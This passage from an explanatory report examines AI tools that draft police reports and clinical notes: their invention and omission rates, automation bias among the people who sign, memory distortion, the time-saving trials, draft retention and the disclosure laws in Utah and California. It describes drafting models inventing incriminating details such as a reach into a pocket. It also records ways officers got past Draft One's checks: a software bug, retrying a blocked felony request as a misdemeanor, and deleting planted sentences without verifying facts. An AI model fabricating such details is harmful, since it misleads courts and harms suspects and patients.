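The reported rate also depends on who checks the drafts. At the Tortus rate, about 35% of average-length notes would contain an invention if the errors were independent, which is three times the share the UC Davis doctors reported. The UC Davis product may have been better, but the Tortus reviewers also had a transcript and checked every sentence, while the UC Davis doctors relied on memory. The doctors' definition of an invention was also narrower, with a separate category for real remarks that the draft had garbled or attributed to the wrong person. Counting those as inventions would raise the UC Davis figure to as much as 21%.

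### Several products, and some newer tests

Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, played six commercial scribes the same recordings of four standardized consultations from a Canadian medical examination. They compared the scribes' output with verbatim transcripts and notes written by doctors. They also added typing, office noise, interruptions and extra voices.

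The team rated the notes from all six AI scribes good to excellent on a three-point scale, but no scribe was consistently free of errors. The most common mistakes included omissions and information placed under the wrong heading. Side conversations and additional speakers made both transcripts and notes less accurate. A good transcript didn't guarantee a good note, and some scribes wrote excellent notes from slightly flawed transcripts. The comparison covered only four consultations, too few to estimate reliably how often the scribes make mistakes.

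Two tests from 2026 looked at situations that the earlier counts left out. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, researchers gave a scribe both video and sound from simulated medication histories. It got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, or about 2%. A data point is a single item such as a drug name or a date of birth, an even smaller unit than a sentence. Ten of the errors were omissions and 36 were wrong entries. The scribe entered nine incorrect birth dates, and for one patient with an allergy to prawns it recorded no known allergies. Omissions usually outnumber false details, but here there were fewer of them, perhaps because the video supplied items that nobody said aloud.

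The other test concerned patients who speak through an interpreter. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two commercial scribes on simulated consultations containing 20 interpreter errors. One scribe repeated 11 of the errors in its notes and the other repeated 12. Of the 10 errors in interpreting the patient's words, one scribe repeated 8 and the other repeated all 10. A note can therefore misreport what the patient said even when it accurately records the interpreter's words.

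The largest counts tested software that is now old. Asgari and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the hospital pilots all ended by February 2025. Models are much better now, so today's rates are probably lower, but measuring the difference would require repeating the sentence-by-sentence count with a current product. Errors do still occur, and in October 2026 Meijer and de Jong wrote that their hospital's scribe sometimes records medication perfectly and is "sometimes plainly wrong".

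### What people get wrong without software

These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often people make the same errors. For that comparison, researchers usually cite *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), in which evaluators checked notes written by people and by older AI models. The average human-written note contained just over one incorrect statement and almost four omissions. GPT-4's notes in the Tortus experiments averaged 0.42 inventions and 3.8 omissions. The software therefore appears to have made fewer false statements and left out about as much.

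That comparison is less reliable than it looks, because incorrect statements include mistakes other than inventions, such as a wrong date or a misunderstood symptom. Evaluators also disagree about what counts as a mistake. The lead clinician in the 2022 study rechecked two of the human notes and found that one did contain two incorrect statements, but the other had nothing wrong with it.

Asgari and colleagues argue that careful engineering can bring error rates below human ones. However, for omissions they compare only the major ones in their best experiments with all the omissions in human notes, which come to four per note. One of those experiments had 10 major and 74 minor omissions in 25 notes, or 3.4 per note. The other did better, with 2.2 major and minor omissions per note and very few inventions. But the researchers chose it as one of the best of 18 after seeing the results, and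 a set-up chosen that way will usually do somewhat worse on new consultations.

It's better to compare notes that people and software wrote about the same encounter. Before the Gold Coast trial began, a senior clinician compared 18 pairs of notes, one by the treating clinician and one by the AI scribe, with a transcript at hand. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy (4.83 out of 5, against 4.67), while the scribe's were clearly more thorough (4.56, against 3.94) and scored higher overall (37.1 out of 40, against 34.6). The assessor belonged to the project team, and with only 18 pairs, the gap in accuracy could easily be chance. Still, O'Kane and colleagues found that other studies also tend to rate AI notes highly for organisation and thoroughness.

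Physicians did better than AI in a test of the notes that emergency departments write when they hand a patient over to another team. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, the physicians' notes averaged 4.90 out of 5 for correctness, and the AI's averaged 4.52. The physicians' notes also scored higher for safety (4.50 to 4.06) and, by a smaller margin, for completeness. In *Clinical Text Summarization*, by contrast, models that researchers had adapted to the task made things up less often than human experts did. That study dates from 2023, and its models summarised written text, so they didn't have to work out what was said and by whom.

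Some evidence suggests that an AI scribe's draft of a conversation tends to be fuller than a clinician's own note, but the evidence doesn't establish whether people or software make fewer errors in general. Omissions are already particularly common in intensive care records, according to *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*. A hospital that adopts a scribe could therefore end up with more complete records that also contain some false details of a kind that a tired doctor would be unlikely to produce.

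### Police drafts

Police have no comparable numbers for AI drafts or, as far as published work shows, for reports that officers write unaided. Calder and colleagues found little research on police tools built on language models and no agreement on how to test them. They point to one exception, the evaluation of ADA, Hertfordshire Constabulary's tool for drafting witness statements.

Because the force had paused the project, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird had only test transcripts and a few closed cases that had been run through ADA afterwards. They compared 14 AI statements with 8 written by people on grammar, readability and style, but not accuracy. The false details they report come from a log of errors found during development. The log doesn't record how many statements had no errors, so it can't be used to calculate how often statements contained false details.

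It does give examples of details that ADA made up. Besides the woman of average height with brown hair, ADA described a man as having "a known history of violence", which hadn't come up in the interview. It put a threat at around 18:00 when the witness had given no time. In another statement, it had the witness say that the weather was clear and that "there were no obstructions to my view" when she saw two people outside a house. Lawyers ask about these conditions when a witness claims to have recognized someone, so the invented details supported an identification.

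Officers told the evaluators that omissions were common too. In one pair of statements about the same events, the officer gave the date of an assault, while ADA wrote only "On a Sunday morning". The statements also differed about an emergency call. The officer wrote that the man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand, while ADA wrote that he took it and disconnected the call. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird don't say which version matched the interview, so the mistake could have been the officer's. Inventions became easier to prevent during development, but some early fixes caused new errors.

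ADA didn't save time either. It produced a first draft within minutes, but according to the force's data, calls took longer, and paperwork afterwards took 48 minutes longer for investigations and 12 minutes longer for incidents that turned out not to be crimes. Overall, the evaluators expected ADA to add 18.5 minutes per incident, or between 43 and 67 minutes per shift. These figures come from a small number of incidents and an early version of the tool. Officers who struggled with writing, including one with dyslexia, found it much more helpful than experienced report writers did. Checking took up much of the time that drafting saved, which may also help explain why the randomized trial of Draft One found no time savings.

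No independent test appears to have measured how often Draft One or Truleo's Field Notes invents or omits details. The randomized trial measured writing speed. Axon's own quality study found better terminology and coherence, and similar completeness, neutrality and objectivity, but those ratings of the writing are not a count of false statements.

The nearest thing to a count comes from police in Essex and Kent, England, who have tested Draft One with 82 people and 560 reports, none of them in live cases. In June 2026, they told Essex's Data Ethics Committee (2026) that they had run 20 old cases through the software and found no inventions. The drafts did leave out finer details, such as exhibit references and victim and witness information, when nobody had said them aloud. The result is encouraging, but the forces were checking a tool they hoped to use, and the sample was small. If one draft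 in ten contained an invention, a batch of 20 would still have none about one time in eight.

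## Does the person who signs catch the errors?

The makers of drafting tools rely on the signer to remove the software's errors, and signers do catch many of them. O'Kane and colleagues cite evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But many speech recognition errors are as obvious as "plant care" in a list of medicines, and believable ones are harder to catch.

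### Noticing, checking and correcting

In the constructed example of the hand near the pocket, the draft had the man reaching into his jacket when his hand had stayed outside it. To fix this, the officer has to suspect that sentence, find out what the man did, and rewrite the sentence along with the order and the reply that the model changed to match. If any of these steps fails, the error stays in the report.

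Suspecting an error is probably the hardest part of catching it, and good prose may make readers less careful. Anthony Berghammer, a data scientist at RTI International, describes an officer who thinks a draft "reads better than anything I could write" and so only skims it. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the same worry about fluent AI text, but found no study that had tested it directly. Omissions are even harder to notice, since the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page.

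A suspicious officer can check the sentence against memory or the recording. Memory is quick but fades. The recording is more reliable, but watching a 20-minute stop takes 20 minutes. Draft One shows the transcript beside the draft, which is much faster to check, but a transcript can't show where a hand was and may also contain invented words. Some signers can't check at all. In interviews for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, one doctor assumed the scribe's notes were accurate even for visits in languages the doctor didn't speak.

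People may also leave a known or suspected error alone because fixing it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. People with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer wrong suggestions.

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on something false or to overlook something the machine left out. An officer might leave in an invented threat, for instance, or forget to add an injury that nobody spoke about. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, heavy workloads, complicated tasks, time pressure and trust in the system all make automation bias more likely, and no known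 remedy reliably removes it. Police often review drafts under these conditions. Ian Adams, the policing researcher, recalls an agency where officers were so busy with calls that they saved their reports for the end of the shift and finished them on overtime.

Trust tends to grow with use. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, told RTI International that people watch a new tool closely and then "get comfy". A 2026 survey of clinicians, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, fits this account. The clinicians said they verified about 70% of what AI drafted for them, on average. They tended to check less if they trusted the tools more, though having seen errors was associated with more checking. Some of the skimming could be sensible, because experienced users may concentrate on the passages where they expect mistakes, but the survey couldn't distinguish this from complacency.

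If signers check drafts less carefully when they trust the software, better software won't necessarily produce more accurate records. Suppose that 10% of drafts contain an invented detail and signers catch 80% of them. Two in every 100 signed records will contain an invented detail. If the software improves until only 4% of drafts contain one, but signers check less carefully and catch only half, the result is still two in every 100. These numbers are made up, but they show why a court can't judge the reliability of signed reports from a vendor's error rate alone.

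### When researchers supply wrong answers on purpose

The most direct test would be to insert believable false details into drafts and count how many the signers remove. Nobody appears to have published such a test of police officers. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people received advice they thought came from AI, some of it deliberately wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

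| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists, who had the images in front of them throughout, misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

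*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made participants less accurate than they were without help, although correct advice made them much more accurate. The same review reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to check, and that adding an explanation doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases trust in a wrong answer. In a randomized trial cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, doctors also followed a language model's diagnostic reasoning when it was wrong.

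These percentages don't carry over directly to police reports or clinical notes. The signer of a report was at the scene, which is a real advantage. But each radiologist had only one suggestion to judge per image and knew where it was, while a signer has to find one bad sentence among several hundred words, most of them true. Errors were also common in the mammogram study (12 in 40), so the radiologists had more chances to become suspicious than users of a good drafting tool would.

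The choice of participants matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to care about tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did their normal kind of work, the bias was much weaker or absent. The mammogram study is a clear exception, so professional expertise can't be the whole explanation.

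*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy items, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. Police officers may be more like the cadets than the public, since they also train for work with serious consequences. But the cadets were taking a short test, while an officer may be reading a fourth draft late in a long night.

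Together, the experiments suggest that officers and doctors will catch more errors than the typical volunteer in a psychology study but will still miss some. They don't show what percentage of errors people will miss when using Draft One or an AI medical scribe.

### How a draft can change the officer's memory

Checking a draft against memory works only if reading the draft doesn't change the memory, and it might. Elizabeth Loftus has spent 50 years showing that people can come to remember events that never happened, including under questioning by police and prosecutors. In one well-known study, described in *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), researchers showed people a fake photograph from their childhood and had them imagine the event it showed over three interviews. Half of the participants developed a complete or partial false memory of it.

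Loftus and MIT researchers have found that AI-generated text and images can alter memories even when people know that AI made them, according to the MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*. An officer who knows that Draft One wrote the report could therefore still absorb a false detail from it, although reading a police report once is a much weaker influence than three interviews with a doctored photograph.

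In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated police report of the same incident, which was either accurate or contained false information, and then took memory tests. The false information significantly impaired their memory. It also changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

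The researchers also tested two safeguards by having some participants actively look for errors in the report and some watch body-camera footage. According to the journal abstract, both largely prevented the damage. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), a conference abstract by the same team, describes the protection as only partial. The two descriptions are compatible, but an agency that relies on these safeguards should expect some false details to get through.

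The participants had only read about the incident. An officer who was there would probably remember it better, and can review a draft within minutes instead of the next day. But officers handle many similar calls, which are easy to confuse, and they may have to testify months later, after rereading the report to prepare. By then, details that came only from the draft may feel as familiar as those the officer witnessed.

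Draft One's default acknowledgement has the officer confirm that the report matches their recollection. If the draft has already changed that recollection, the officer can honestly sign a false report. Cross-examination may not help much either, because the officer will sound sincere.

Stanley raises a related objection that applies even to accurate drafts. An officer's memory and the body-camera recording are separate sources of evidence that can expose mistakes in each other. If software writes the report from the recording and the officer then remembers the report, the officer's memory is no longer fully independent of the recording. Stanley wants officers to give their own account before they see any video or other evidence. That first account may contain errors or gaps that the recording could have fixed, but the officer can still consult the recording afterwards, and a later reader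 can then see what changed.

Writing also helps people remember. Adams, a former police officer, told RTI International that old colleagues sometimes call to ask about incidents he attended but can't recall, because he never wrote anything about them. He expects officers to remember less as their job shifts from writing reports to reviewing them. This seems obvious to him from experience, and it's plausible, but neither he nor Quinn cited a study of police officers. Adams doesn't want to ban the tools. He suggests that officers start with an outline, rough notes or a spoken account, have the model turn that into a draft, and then check every sentence themselves.

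### The checks built into Draft One

Axon designed several features to make officers read their drafts. The table lists the main ones as its user guide describes them, with the easiest way for a hurried officer to get past each.

| Check | What the agency can change | How to pass without checking facts |
|---|---|---|
| Bracketed blanks for missing information | The guide offers no setting to remove them | Delete the brackets and their contents |
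| Planted absurd sentences | Optional | Delete only the absurd sentences |
| Minimum amount of editing, from 10% to 40% of words | Optional, and can be a recommendation only | Move or delete words |
| Typed name under an acknowledgement | The wording | Type the name |

The blanks are probably the most useful of these because they show the officer where to add information missing from the recording, but they don't help where the model has filled a gap itself, as in the pocket example.

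The planted sentences test only whether someone has read the draft. They appear once the officer inserts the draft into the report, and the software won't accept the report until they're removed. An officer who skims past them will get an error message and can then go back to look for the sentences about squirrels. Finding those takes much less attention than questioning a sentence about a hand and a pocket. Stanley reports that Axon's chief executive said of the feature in 2024 that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it".

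The editing requirement measures how many words changed, which is a poor guide to whether anyone checked the draft. Moving a sentence counts as a change, and so does deleting an accurate paragraph. An officer who watches the whole recording and finds nothing wrong still has to change the draft. The doctors in the UC Davis pilot typically changed 9% of the words in their drafts, so many of them would have fallen short of even Axon's lowest threshold.

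Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug in its software had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times, according to public records obtained by the digital rights group EFF.

No published study appears to have tested whether any of these features leads officers to catch more false details. The best indirect evidence comes from Spearing and colleagues, who found that people who actively looked for errors were less affected by them. This suggests that a check can help if it gets officers to question the content. It is unknown whether a silly sentence does that or just teaches officers to look for silly sentences. Axon could find out fairly easily by planting believable errors instead, such as the wrong car color, and counting how many officers remove them. The software would need a very reliable way to delete any that remained before the report was filed.

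### Careful checking uses up the saved time

A drafting tool saves time only if reading and correcting the draft takes less time than writing the report would have. According to figures from police in Fort Collins, Draft One saves an officer 15 minutes per report. If the officer then watched all of a 20-minute recording to check the draft, the report would take longer than it would without the tool.

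Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) ran the best test of the time savings so far, reported in *No Man's Hand*. In May 2024, they randomly assigned 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, either to use Draft One (42 officers) or to write reports as usual (43). They published their analysis plan in advance. They used the department's records system to measure the time between an officer opening a report and submitting it for review, for 755 reports.

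The main analysis estimated that reports took about 30 minutes less with Draft One, but the standard error was about 40 minutes, so the difference could easily be chance. The average was unstable because a few reports had stayed open for a very long time. When the researchers dropped the longest 5%, reports with Draft One took about three minutes longer than other reports, which took roughly 47 minutes. The standard error was about 3.5 minutes, so the plausible range runs from about four minutes faster to ten minutes slower. That range allows for a small saving, but not a cut of 50% or 82% in total time. A separate analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect.

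Adams and colleagues suggest two explanations besides the time officers spend on review. Many officers already used templates for common incidents, and much of the work in a report is entering data about people and property, which Draft One didn't do. The tool could therefore have sped up writing the narrative without much effect on the total time. But if the narrative took a third of the 47 minutes and the tool halved that, it would save about eight minutes, which is still outside the plausible range.

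The trial covered one department and an early version of the product, and the officers' training centered on a 17-minute video. The officers might have become faster with practice. Adams says he had expected the tool to save time and was surprised by the result. Manchester decided not to buy the tool. Axon had quoted more than $500,000 for the full package, or 23% of the department's budget after staff pay. Draft One alone would have taken about 11%.

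About half of the officers who had used the tool nevertheless said that it saved them time. Many of the favorable figures for AI drafting come from similar reports by users. The 82% time saving that Axon advertised came from a testimonial by the Fort Collins police, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. The times that the same department gave KQED work out to a 65% saving.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also tried Draft One for three months and decided against it. The deputy chief said the department had hoped for significant time savings, but "we did not find that to be the case". EFF reports that reviewing the drafts took up some of the time officers saved by not writing them. Hertfordshire's witness statement tool, ADA, slowed the work down.

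### Modest savings in medicine

Medical scribes have done somewhat better. Rotenstein and colleagues (2026) found that the scribes saved clinicians about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient time, or just under 3%, according to a summary by Adams published by the ACLU. Work after hours didn't fall. The clinicians had chosen to use the scribes, so the saving might be smaller among less keen colleagues.

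Harvey and colleagues found almost the same number in the Hawaii pilot, where frequent users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, a reduction of 21%. These users' after-hours work fell by 3.6 minutes a day, which could be due to chance. The clinicians' own impressions were much more favorable. Before the pilot, 32% said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and afterwards 8% did. The survey covered all 79 clinicians, while the time logs covered only the frequent users, so the two results aren't perfectly comparable. Still, the gap between the logs and the clinicians' impressions resembles the one in Manchester. It may partly reflect real relief, since the clinicians also found note-writing less mentally demanding.

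These savings depend on how much checking people do. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues review, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The frequent users in Hawaii had spent only about seven minutes per appointment on notes before they got the scribe, so thorough editing could use up most of the possible gain. Of the notes they rated, clinicians in the pilot signed 21% without edits, and they may not have checked all of those. Doctors interviewed for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* said careful review took enough time to reduce the benefit.

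AI-drafted replies to patients' messages create the same conflict. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers compared AI replies with real ones, using 146,000 conversations, and concluded that doctors may spend more time editing a draft than writing the message themselves. At a large New York health system, staff used only 19.4% of the drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts they used, and that time savings were inconsistent.

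### What Axon says

Axon maintains that departments can save time and still have officers review the reports. A company representative told Police Magazine that the software could save 70% to 80% of report-writing time. In its 2025 product sheet, *Draft One*, Axon calculates that if eight officers each save an hour per shift, the agency gains the equivalent of another eight-hour shift. In the same sheet, the company promises that an officer must review every report and confirm its accuracy.

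Axon has changed the product in ways that could make review faster. Officers can now answer prompts about missing details before the software writes anything, which should leave them with less to correct. The guide also tells officers to discard a draft if fixing it would take longer than writing the report themselves. This is sensible, but an officer has to read the draft fairly carefully to know whether to discard it.

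The Manchester trial can't show how well the current version works, so the time savings may be larger now. But Adams says that "there is not a single independent evaluation" supporting vendors' claims to police departments. The results from medicine make a modest time saving believable. A very large one would raise the question of how closely officers were reading, so a useful trial would need to measure both missed errors and time.

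### Second review by a supervisor

Police departments usually have a sergeant or other supervisor approve a report after the officer signs it. If each reviewer independently catches half of the errors, only a quarter get through. But more will probably get through, because the errors an officer misses tend to be believable, and the sergeant will find them believable too. The sergeant usually wasn't at the scene, so has no memory of it for the draft to distort, but also has only the recording to check the report against.

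In a more recent experiment, Adams and his team asked 92 supervisors to review 80 reports from the randomized trial, 20 of which officers had drafted with AI. The supervisors had been approving reports for an average of about 22 years. They weren't told which reports involved AI, and when asked to guess, they did no better than chance.

The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. This is some evidence, though not strong, that experienced readers can sense a problem. The p-value was 0.038, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 26. The researchers also tested several qualities, which made a chance finding more likely, and they found no reliable difference in overall quality. The ratings measure how accurate the reports seemed, not how many false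 statements they contained.

Supervisors approved about 22% of the reports, whether or not AI had helped to write them. They were clearly willing to send reports back, but they were no stricter with the AI-assisted ones, even though they had doubts about them and rated them as less complete. The lower completeness ratings make sense, because the tool works from a transcript and can't see anything. Adams and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that AI might save supervisors time by reducing rejections, but these results give no sign of that.

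Axon's own quality study was more favorable. In it, 24 experts rated 118 narratives, half of them written with Draft One, but Axon chose the narratives from customers in its improvement program.

Supervisors can still catch contradictions, missing witnesses and searches without a stated reason. But a sergeant would have to watch the video to catch the false movement in the pocket example. Otherwise, the error could even help the report get approved, because a sergeant who looks for a reason for the search will find one in the sentence the software made up.

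## Can anyone tell afterwards which words the machine wrote?

By the time a sergeant approves the report about the hand near the pocket, the sentence the software made up looks just like the ones the officer wrote. If the man's lawyer asks a year later where "reached into his jacket pocket" came from, the officer may not remember. Reading the report closely won't settle it either, since the 92 supervisors who tried to guess which reports involved AI did no better than chance. The lawyer needs a provenance record, and how much of it survives depends on the product, the agency's settings and, in at least two US states, the law.

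### What a full record would contain

In *Generative Suspicion*, Resch lists the material that defense lawyers should request when AI helped write a police report. The list includes every draft, the officer's inputs, the software version and settings, the edit history, and logs with times and user names. He compares these records to a laboratory's bench notes, which let someone else check or repeat a test. The table applies a shorter version of the list to the pocket example.

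| Item | What it would show | What its loss would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The officer said the hand was "right by your pocket". The video might show the hand itself. | Whether the report matches the event |
| Transcript | The software transcribed both remarks correctly. | Whether the error began in the transcription or the drafting |
| Details the officer added before drafting | The officer said nothing there about reaching. | Whether the officer supplied the false movement |
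| AI draft | "Reached into" was there before anyone edited the text. | Whether the software or a person wrote those words |
| Edit history | The officer changed other sentences and left this one alone. | Who changed what, and when |
| Software version and settings | Which model wrote the draft, at what length, and which checks the agency had turned on | Whether other reports from the same set-up could have the same fault |
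| Signer's identity | Which officer adopted the sentence | Who has to answer for it |

The recording and the AI draft matter most, and the lawyer needs both. The recording can show that the report is wrong, but without the draft, an officer who overlooked the software's mistake looks the same as one who lied to justify a search. EFF points out that this could also help a dishonest officer, because departments punish lying severely and might go easier on someone who blames the software. The lawyer still needs the recording because the draft can show only that the software wrote the words, not that they are false.

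EFF gives another example, the word "yeah", which people often say just to show that they are listening. If a report says that a suspect agreed with an accusation, a lawyer would want to hear the "yeah" on the recording and find out whether the officer or the software wrote it up as a confession.

Nobody can reliably recreate a lost draft by running the recording through the software again. Resch notes that a language model can give different outputs for the same input. The company may also have updated the model since, and the new run would not include anything the officer typed or said before the original run.

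### What EFF found in 2025

EFF sent public records requests to dozens of police agencies that it believed were using Draft One, and published its findings in July 2025. In its usual set-up at that time, Draft One didn't save the first draft or any later version. The officer edited the text in a browser window and copied it into the department's own records system, and the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. An officer could also generate several drafts from one recording, and there would be no record of whether they differed.

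Axon had deliberately designed the product to delete its drafts. At a roundtable about the product, its senior manager for generative AI said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Disclosure means handing material over to the other side in a case, and a defense lawyer can ask for a saved draft. The manager also said that deletion helped customers because they wouldn't have to worry about extra copies of a report.

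Another Axon executive argued that an officer who writes in a word processor doesn't have to save every version. That's reasonable for an officer's own rewording, since few people would want a file of every sentence an officer typed and then changed. But a word processor, unlike Draft One, doesn't supply any of the facts. EFF answered that a Draft One report has two contributors, the company and the officer, and could count as two records.

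The logs recorded little more than when an officer requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed a setting. EFF found no way for a department to export a list of all the officers who had used Draft One or all the reports drafted with it, so an auditor might have to open hundreds of officers' logs one at a time.

Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't produce a list of their Draft One reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure statement in each of its Draft One reports, so staff could search for the words "draft one". They found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025.

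Axon had better information than its customers about which reports were drafted with its Draft One software. In August 2024, a Politico reporter asked police in Frederick, Colorado, for their Draft One reports, and the department struggled to find them. An Axon representative first said that the software had no filter for finding such reports and that the search was "not going to be graceful". The company then said that it tracked these reports internally, and exported the data itself.

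Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes a program for participating agencies in which a language model compares each draft with the report the officer submitted, removes personal details and summarizes the edits. Axon can keep the summaries for up to seven years. They leave out names and dates, so they would be useless in a particular case, but Axon could use them to see which kinds of error officers keep fixing. Nobody has published a count of errors in police drafts, and this would be close to one.

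EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, and its conclusion that Axon built Draft One to avoid accountability is partly a judgment about Axon's motive. The facts behind it are harder to dispute because they come from Axon's own manuals, emails and staff.

### What Axon has changed

The March 2026 edition of Axon's user guide describes a setting that keeps the original AI draft, which narrows the biggest gap in tracing which words the AI wrote. Axon had scheduled the setting for release in December 2025 and cites new legislation as the reason for adding it. Administrators can download the saved drafts as plain text, each marked as AI-generated. The setting is available only to US agencies. It is off by default so that the software doesn't store drafts before an agency has updated its record-keeping rules.

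Where an agency sets the software to save the AI draft, anyone with access to both texts can compare it with the signed report. In the pocket example, they would see that "reached into" was in the draft and remained in the signed report. The software doesn't save the versions in between, so if the two texts differ, the comparison won't show whether the officer or the sergeant made the change.

A less obvious gap is that Draft One doesn't keep the details an officer adds aloud before it writes the narrative. Axon introduced these spoken additions in 2025 because officers sometimes forget to describe things on camera, don't get the chance or find it awkward, according to its release notes (2025). Draft One works the additions into the narrative, but the log records only that the officer made some.

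The saved draft is weaker evidence than it seems because it doesn't separate the officer's additions from the model's inventions. Suppose the man reaches into his pocket in the draft but not in the transcript, and the log shows that the officer added details. The draft would read the same whether the model invented the movement or the officer typed "he reached in his pocket", truthfully or not, and the model tidied it up. The officer's additions are also the part of the report least likely to appear anywhere else, since officers are supposed to add what the microphone missed.

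Drafts can still be deleted under the new setting. An agency can set the software to delete each draft along with the footage it came from. Axon warns agencies against this if their policy is to keep reports longer than footage. In Axon's records system, clearing a report from someone's record also deletes the draft. Blacking out part of a narrative when a case is partly sealed deletes the whole draft unless someone has downloaded it first.

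The logs have improved. Administrators can now run one report on Draft One use across the whole agency, which solves much of Lafayette's problem. The log also includes the incident type and charge level the officer entered with each request. If the software blocks a request for a felony report and the officer tries again a minute later with the charge changed to a misdemeanor, a supervisor can see both requests.

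Some log entries remain ambiguous. An officer can copy part of a draft in short pieces without signing, and the log will then contain a request and no signature, just as it would if the officer had read the draft and thrown it away.

Style may become an even poorer clue to which words the machine wrote. Axon's undated *Detailed Description of Use Case* explains how Draft One is to learn each agency's preferred wording and format by comparing drafts with finished reports. The software will keep a rule only if the pattern appears in more than 60% of the pairs, and it deletes the pairs within six hours. Officers should then have less to edit, and the software's sentences will look more like their own. An agency's drafts can also change from month to month as the software learns, which is one more reason to record the version and settings behind each report.

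### Why scribes' recordings disappear

Police departments store body-camera footage as evidence whether or not anyone drafts a report from it. Clinics don't routinely keep recordings of consultations. Most consultations weren't recorded before ambient scribes, and the audio a scribe captures is usually used only to produce the note.

Once the note exists, privacy law favors deleting the audio. Data protection rules in the European Union and Britain require organizations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. A recorded consultation can include remarks about a patient's marriage, drinking or relatives that no clinician would put in a note. A data breach could seriously harm a hospital that stores thousands of these recordings. Nabla, which built its medical tool on Whisper, told the Associated Press in 2024 that it erased the original audio for data safety reasons.

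Once the clinic deletes the audio, the patient loses the best evidence of a mistake. If a scribe missed an allergy, as one did in the simulated medication histories, and the patient noticed a month after the deletion, they would have only their memory to dispute a signed note. A saved transcript would help, unless the speech recognition had caused the error.

Deletion also makes it harder to measure how often scribes go wrong with real patients, because reviewers have nothing to check the notes against.

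How long to keep the draft is a separate question from how long to keep the audio. The vendor in the UC Davis pilot measured how much doctors had changed their drafts, so it must have kept both versions at least long enough to compare them. Keeping an AI draft is far less intrusive than keeping a recording, because the draft contains roughly what the note contains. A clinic could therefore keep the draft with the note and delete the audio after the patient has had time to read the note and object. This wouldn't satisfy everyone, since even a few weeks of stored audio is a risk, but it would preserve the evidence while the patient is most likely to remember what was said.

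Legal duties to label AI text are also narrower in medicine than under the new police laws. California's AB 3030, in force since 2025, requires a disclaimer on AI-generated messages to patients about their clinical information. It exempts messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed, and it doesn't cover the notes in patients' charts. For police reports, California's lawmakers later required both review and disclosure.

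### The laws in Utah and California

Until October 2025, Utah was the only state that made police disclose using AI in a report, according to Ferguson's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*. Utah's law is SB 180, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). California followed with SB 524, now *Penal Code section 13663*. The state's public defenders sponsored the bill, and their director, Kate Chatfield, argued in a California State Senate press release that "too often, police narratives become the default truth".

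| | Utah, SB 180 | California, SB 524 |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | May 7, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| Who must comply | Law enforcement agencies | State and local agencies that employ peace officers |
| Which documents | Police reports and other law enforcement records | Official reports, meaning the final versions that officers sign |
| Disclosure statement | A disclaimer that the record contains AI-generated content, with no set wording | A set sentence and the name of every AI program used, on each page or within the text |
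| Who vouches for the content | The author, who certifies having read and reviewed it for accuracy | The person who prepared it, whose signature verifies that the facts are true and correct |
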